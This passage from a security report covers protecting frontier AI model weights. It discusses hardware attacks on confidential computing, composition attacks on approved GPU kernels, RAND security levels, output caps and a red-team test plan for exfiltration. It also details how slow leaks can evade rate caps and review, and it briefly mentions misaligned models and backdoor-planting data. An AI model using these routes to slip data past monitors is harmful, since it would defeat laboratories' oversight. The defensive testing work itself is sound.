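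Battering RAM, an attack from the Belgian university KU Leuven, makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address they control. TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, without altering it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to a weakness in the processor's memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted result as long as the key doesn't change.

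TEE.fail exploits this while the processor signs an attestation report. The signing program fills a table with values, then uses successive pieces of its secret key to choose which ones to look up. The attacker records the encrypted form of each value as it enters the table, then watches which forms the program reads back. Each match reveals a piece of the key, and observing a single signature is enough to recover it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

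*DDRop* instead relies on the processor being unable to check that encrypted memory holds the latest value. The interposer causes an error as the processor writes, then blocks the warning, so the memory module discards the write and the processor later reads the old data as if it were new. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this to take over the tables that control which memory each virtual machine can access.

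The researchers then started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program. The processor signed the false measurement, and the backdoored machine passed attestation. A key service would therefore send such a machine the decryption key. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode stops DDRop from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, but it doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own. In the default mode, the researchers could also switch a victim's machine into debug mode, copy its memory and put everything back. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success.

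The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first active interposer attack on DDR5, the memory in current cloud servers. The parts for one attack device cost $159 when building ten, excluding research and assembly. The designs and code are public, so later attackers can skip much of that research.

The vendors have offered little help against interposers. Intel and AMD consider the attacks in *TEE.fail* out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. NVIDIA's GPUs are also exposed because their protection depends on the processor. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models for these GPUs exclude physical attacks too.

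The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that runs its own guarded building, as long as the company doesn't rely on the hardware to protect the weights from a technician inside the building. *TEE Anchor* also says that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, since someone has to install the device. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and legally compelled access as ways to get it installed.

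An attacker could buy a genuine Intel server, extract its attestation key at home, and use that key to sign false evidence. Guards at the laboratory can't prevent this, and a key service that accepted any genuine Intel processor would accept that evidence. Chuang and colleagues recommend listing the individual processors known to be in secure places and refusing all others. The laboratory knows which machines it owns, so it can easily apply this rule, which is probably the most useful response to these attacks.

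Per-job identity also helps here. The key service should require both valid evidence and a credential for the inference server, so that forging the evidence or stealing the credential is not enough on its own. The identity issuer and the approved list should not depend on the same administrator account.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include building protection against physical attacks into the isolated hardware. The servers in these demonstrations lacked that protection.

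### Approved operations that combine to leak data

In current systems, the main processor decrypts the weights before passing them to the GPU, so a poisoned library in the approved server can copy them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter arrangement in which only the GPU can obtain the key, and the processor passes along encrypted weights that it can't read. Of the measures in this section, this one comes closest to protecting the weights from compromised code in an authorized job, because most of the job's code would never have access to the decrypted weights.

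Thiergart and colleagues would require this arrangement for SL5. The GPU would block the host's access to GPU memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt its results before restoring that access. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short because they still depend on the CPU to isolate their memory and check their code.

Even then, the processor controls the GPU by sending it a sequence of small programs called kernels, which multiply matrices, move data or prepare results. Suppose the laboratory has signed two kernels that inference needs, one that copies a block of memory and another that encrypts the output area and sends it to the host. A compromised server could use the first to copy weights into the output area and the second to send them out. If the output key belongs to an account the attacker controls, the attacker can decrypt the weights even though the GPU has run only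 approved code.

Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. Checking every possible combination is hopeless. With 50 approved kernels, there are

50⁵ = 312.5 million

possible sequences of just five steps, before counting the different memory addresses each step could use.

They suggest two answers. One is to approve sequences as well as kernels. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, puts this check and control of the AI processor's memory in that processor's firmware, so the laboratory no longer has to trust the main processor. The firmware would refuse the copy-and-send sequence because no approved task contains it. The laboratory would have to describe every legitimate sequence in advance, including variations for different request lengths and batch sizes. It would also need a chip maker to build the feature, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that such hardware takes years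 to develop.

The other answer is to use the larger verified blocks of computation mentioned earlier, called fused kernels, which each carry out several operations as a single program. A fused kernel might take in an encrypted request and return only encrypted answer tokens, with no separate instruction for copying memory. Five fused kernels allow 3,125 possible five-step sequences instead of 312.5 million. This approach doesn't need a new chip feature to check sequences, but each change to the model's design could mean writing and verifying the kernels again.

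Both methods suit a stable inference server better than research. An interpretability researcher who wants to copy out a model's internal values needs much the same operation that the rules are meant to block. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either method is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Both methods also leave the model's outputs as a channel for leaking data. A verified kernel still returns tokens to the server, and a compromised server can choose which requests to run and when to send the replies, so the laboratory still needs its egress cap as a backstop.

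## Choosing and testing controls for each security level

Every control that could stop compromised code costs money or slows down research, so a laboratory has to decide how far to go, based mostly on who is likely to attack it. For each of its five security levels, RAND lists the controls it considers the minimum for stopping that level's attacker. It offers these lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a compliance standard.

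### RAND's benchmarks from SL2 to SL5

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The table lists the controls that matter most for jobs that read the weights.

| Level | Weight access | Interfaces | Isolation | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Relevant employees only, using physical security keys | No special interface | Weights on servers, never on laptops | Security chips that check a device at start-up, carried over from SL1 |
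| SL3 | No direct read access, even for authorized users | Reviewed functions, capped output or an isolated network | Machines that run nothing less secure | As for SL2 |
| SL4 | A wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the interface code take effect | Simple requests, through hardware that can't run arbitrary code | Physically separate systems with a hardware cap on total output | Confidential computing with physical protection, running only audited and signed code |
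| SL5 | Nobody works on the system alone | Outside connections only for critical production uses | A completely isolated network, or special devices that hold the weights | Devices that can run the model but can't output its weights |

SL3 brings the biggest change for weight-reading jobs. Under SL2 the whole development team may have access, and RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model. At SL3 it removes direct read access because anyone who can read the file can copy it, and suggests three replacements:

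- **Reviewed functions.** An inference service accepts text and returns tokens. For fine-tuning, a researcher sends data through the model and receives the final layer's results, then sends corrections back without seeing the weights. Functions that look harmless can still leak. If one returns a single weight by its position, an attacker can call it until they have them all.
- **Capped output.** Researchers run any code they like, but the environment limits the total amount of data that leaves, for example to less than 1% of the weights' size per year.
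- **An isolated network.** Researchers work freely on machines with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND also wants any code that touches the weights to be simple and use as little outside code as possible. Of the SL3 controls, this one deals most directly with compromised code in an authorized job, because each library the laboratory removes from its inference server is one fewer for an attacker to poison.

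Under the capped-output option, the invented laboratory should set a limit on total output first and then divide it among the researchers. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 50 gigabytes a month, and would need three months to steal a checkpoint compressed fourteen-fold to about 144 gigabytes. If the laboratory limited total yearly output to 1% of the weights' size, or 20 gigabytes, the same theft would take about seven years.

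### The dispute over output limits

At SL4, the output cap covers every continuous connection out of the protected system. RAND gives 5% of the weights' size per year as an example but says the right figure needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work.

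In the invented laboratory, the cap's effect seems to depend on the job. Five percent of 2 terabytes is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. The cap would hardly affect the training run, which sends out 10 kilobits per second. The inference server sends customers 45 gigabytes a day and would use up the year's allowance in just over two days.

RAND's SL5 limit is oddly looser than its SL4 example for a model of this size. It allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network by any means, six times as much. A compressed checkpoint could again get out in three months. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the people who approve each transfer, and RAND expects transfers to be rare.

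The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lists of controls for SL4 and SL5 are therefore weaker evidence about what works. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

### The role of per-job identity at each level

RAND's benchmarks don't mention per-job identity, so its role has to be inferred from the controls they do list.

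RAND's recommendations match per-job identity most closely at SL2, where the security team should track which people, devices, services and processes can reach which resources, and remove unneeded permissions. A laboratory whose jobs share one credential can't do this for individual jobs, so per-job identity is close to a requirement at SL2. It also helps most there, because the attackers are mostly opportunists.

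At SL3, per-job identity can allow only the reviewed interfaces to read the weights. The invented laboratory could build one research service that holds the model and offers a few approved functions. Fine-tuning, interpretability and the evaluation that loads the model would call this service instead of reading the checkpoint. That would reduce the number of jobs that read the weights from five to three and the illustrative yearly chance of exposure from 6.8% to 4.9%, though attackers could still target the service.

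At SL4 and SL5, per-job identity is a supporting control. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the laboratory's storage policy, egress rules and key service all trust the same identity issuer, they count as one layer. A hardware output cap would count as a second, because it limits output regardless of which job sent the data.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

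The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, published version 0.1 of the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only preparations that take years, such as constructing buildings and getting new features into chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although this doesn't imply endorsement, according to the acknowledgments.

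The design places one protected area inside another. The outer area is an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models. It can span several guarded sites, joined by links that pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The inner area consists of the weight enclaves, which run all jobs with direct access to the weights. Experiments written and carried out by AI models run in confined environments elsewhere on the air-gapped network.

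Under "allow by exception", an enclave runs only programs that the organization has tested and signed. The enclave also requires dual authorization, so two approved people must agree to any sensitive operation on the weights or their keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must belong to the most heavily vetted of five staff tiers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing dual authorization by splitting a cryptographic secret between the two. If each half stays on its owner's physical device, stealing two account tokens, as the attacker did at LiteLLM, would not be enough to authorize an operation.

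The draft's section on identification and authentication covers AI processors rather than jobs. Before exchanging data, processors would prove their identity to each other with keys built into their hardware, without relying on the host machine. Workload identity could still determine which job may use which model, but an attacker who controlled the host could no longer impersonate a processor.

This would slow researchers down. Suppose an interpretability researcher normally tries ten versions of a script in a day. If testing and signing each version took one working day, and each version depended on the last result, the same work would take two weeks. Work that doesn't need the weights would be less affected because it can run outside the enclave. The draft's limits on transfers between enclaves might also rule out training across several sites.

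Thiergart and colleagues highlight three open questions, including whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data, such as training examples that plant a backdoor in a model. The draft requires screening incoming data even though the second question is unresolved.

It is unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. This matters most for compromised code, because an engineer who passes vetting but secretly works for a foreign state can get malicious code through the approved process. The draft also lacks measures designed for a misaligned AI model, though a later revision may add them.

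### Choosing the invented laboratory's next control

The table starts from the laboratory's current setup, which has per-job identity and five jobs that read the weights. Each row adds to the controls in the rows above it. The choices are this report's judgement, based on its earlier analysis, and not RAND's.

| Target | Attacker | Remaining path to the weights | Next control to add | Cost to operations |
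|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A forgotten debug job, a broad machine role or a stray copy of the checkpoint | A monthly audit of permissions and a search for copies | Some engineering time, and a few jobs that stop working |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A poisoned package or a malicious code change in a weight-reading job | Destination limits and a 10 Mbit/s cap at the gateway, then the research service and two-person approval of code changes | Slower releases, and researchers lose direct access to the weights |
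| SL4 | State groups in their standard operations | Unknown flaws in the gateway, the host machines or the identity issuer | A hardware output cap, then attested key release | New equipment, and the public service no longer fits under the cap |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Recruited staff, tampered hardware or approved operations combined to leak data | A weight enclave in a guarded building | No public service from this model, no interactive research on the weights and probably no multi-site training |

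In the SL3 row, the outbound limits come before any finer division of identities because every way of stealing the model ends with the data leaving. The limits are also quicker to set up than the research service, which needs new software and a security review of each function.

The laboratory has a business decision to make about the SL4 row. It could stop offering the frontier model to the public and serve a smaller one, or keep the public service and accept SL3 for the frontier model. It can't claim SL4 for the model while the public copy is only at SL3, because the attacker will steal the less protected copy. RAND makes the same point about less secure copies of the weights.

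RAND advises finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, unless an organization must move up several levels in a few years. If the laboratory needs SL4 in two years, it should order the hardware now, while it is still auditing permissions. It shouldn't delay the audit, because the new hardware won't help if all 200 jobs can read a scratch copy of the weights.

### Testing with a harmless theft

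A laboratory can test its controls by trying to steal its own data. RAND includes two such tests at SL4. In one, sometimes called blue-dye testing, software inside the protected system keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address. In the other, a team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get data out. A laboratory aiming for SL3 also has good reason to run both, since it too depends on limits on outbound data.

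The invented laboratory could test its inference server as follows.

1. **Make a dummy checkpoint.** Staff save a model with random weights in the frontier model's format, at the full 2 terabytes. They also prepare a 144-gigabyte file to represent a compressed copy.
2. **Start a separate copy of the job.** It has the same software and network rules as the real server, but its identity can read only the dummy. The test code must never run beside the real weights, because a mistake in it could cause a real leak.
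3. **Add the test code as a library,** using the normal build process. The on-call staff must not know about the test, or the detection time will be meaningless.
4. **Try every route out.** The code tries an address that isn't on the permitted list, another customer's account at the same cloud provider, an internal service that can forward data, the logs, and answers to test accounts. The laboratory owns every receiving machine and account.
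5. **Vary the speed.** Some runs use the whole cap, and others send slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic.
6. **Repeat with one control switched off at a time.** From SL3 upwards, RAND wants each security layer tested independently and counts the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

The testers record four things. They count the bytes that reach the receiving end, because the sender's count would include data that the gateway blocked. Time to detection runs from the first byte sent until a person or an automatic rule recognizes the theft and identifies the right job. Time to shutdown runs from then until the last byte arrives, so it includes the time needed to stop every copy of the job. They also list each rule that should have blocked the data but didn't, and why it failed.

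For a theft at a steady rate, the first three measurements are related:

bytes out = rate × (time to detection + time to shutdown).

To set the pass mark, the laboratory needs to know how much data would be useful to a thief. RAND advises assuming that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of the file size. The laboratory's 144-gigabyte figure already includes this reduction, and allowing a tenth of that amount to escape gives a limit of about 14 gigabytes. At 10 Mbit/s, staff would have just over three hours to notice and stop the theft.

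A run passes if it meets three conditions:

- Less than 14 gigabytes arrives.
- No data reaches a destination outside the permitted list.
- Staff or automatic rules stop every copy of the job without a hint from the testers.

It fails if any of these conditions isn't met. An alert that staff see and dismiss, as happened at OpenAI in June, also counts as a failure. The results below are invented.

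| Test | Bytes out | Time to detection | Time to shutdown | Rule bypassed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted address, full speed | 0 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | None | Pass |
| Internal service that forwards data, 10 Mbit/s | 4.5 GB | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | Destination list | Fail |
| Answers to test accounts, 10 Mbit/s | 6 GB | 70 minutes | 10 minutes | Output review | Pass |
| Answers to test accounts, 0.8 Mbit/s for two weeks | 121 GB | Never | Testers ended the run | Output review | Fail |

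The second run fails because data escaped by a route that the destination list was supposed to block, even though the amount was small. The last run is the most worrying because it sent out most of a compressed checkpoint while staying within both the rate cap and the daily total. A laboratory that tested only at full speed would have missed this leak.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, about 44 megabytes would leave at 10 Mbit/s. At 10 Gbit/s, it would be about 44 gigabytes, three times the laboratory's limit, so even a shutdown this fast can't replace the cap.

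One successful run proves little. Even if staff caught the theft in each of 20 independent runs, the true rate of missed thefts could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Automation makes it practical to run hundreds of tests, and the laboratory should repeat them after any change to the network or the inference software. Automated tests cover only the routes someone thought to include, so RAND also calls for a team that searches for new ones.

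The laboratory should also test how compromised code might get in. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an outside team employee credentials and access to the source code. The team could use an inference engineer's account to submit the test library for review. If the reviewers reject it, the laboratory should record that the review worked but still run the theft test, since reviewers might miss a better-disguised library.

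### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

Anthropic has published which attackers it doesn't claim to stop. Its 2025 protections excluded sophisticated insiders, and its February 2026 risk report excluded state attackers who use novel chains of unknown flaws. The report's August edition excludes both groups, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). In that edition, Anthropic said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard and that it is investing heavily to meet it.

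On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal says the newspaper attributed this to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters couldn't independently verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

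Anthropic's objection has some merit. Outsiders cannot see many of the controls that determine whether a company meets SL3, including how many jobs can read the weights and how low the egress limits are. An assessment made without that information could be too harsh or too generous.

Anthropic's statements nevertheless support a rating below full SL3. A system at SL3 should stop insiders as well as criminal groups, but Anthropic places sophisticated insiders out of scope. The evidence about OpenAI's level is thinner because it rests on the unnamed sources and Rosen's assessment. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that OpenAI's isolation had serious gaps at the time, but OpenAI has since changed its network design.

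The measures Rosen recommends resemble the lower rows of the invented laboratory's table. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, lists them as isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of the supply chain and restricting employees' access, and notes that they could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to. Rosen also wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, which they can't get by spending more on their own security.
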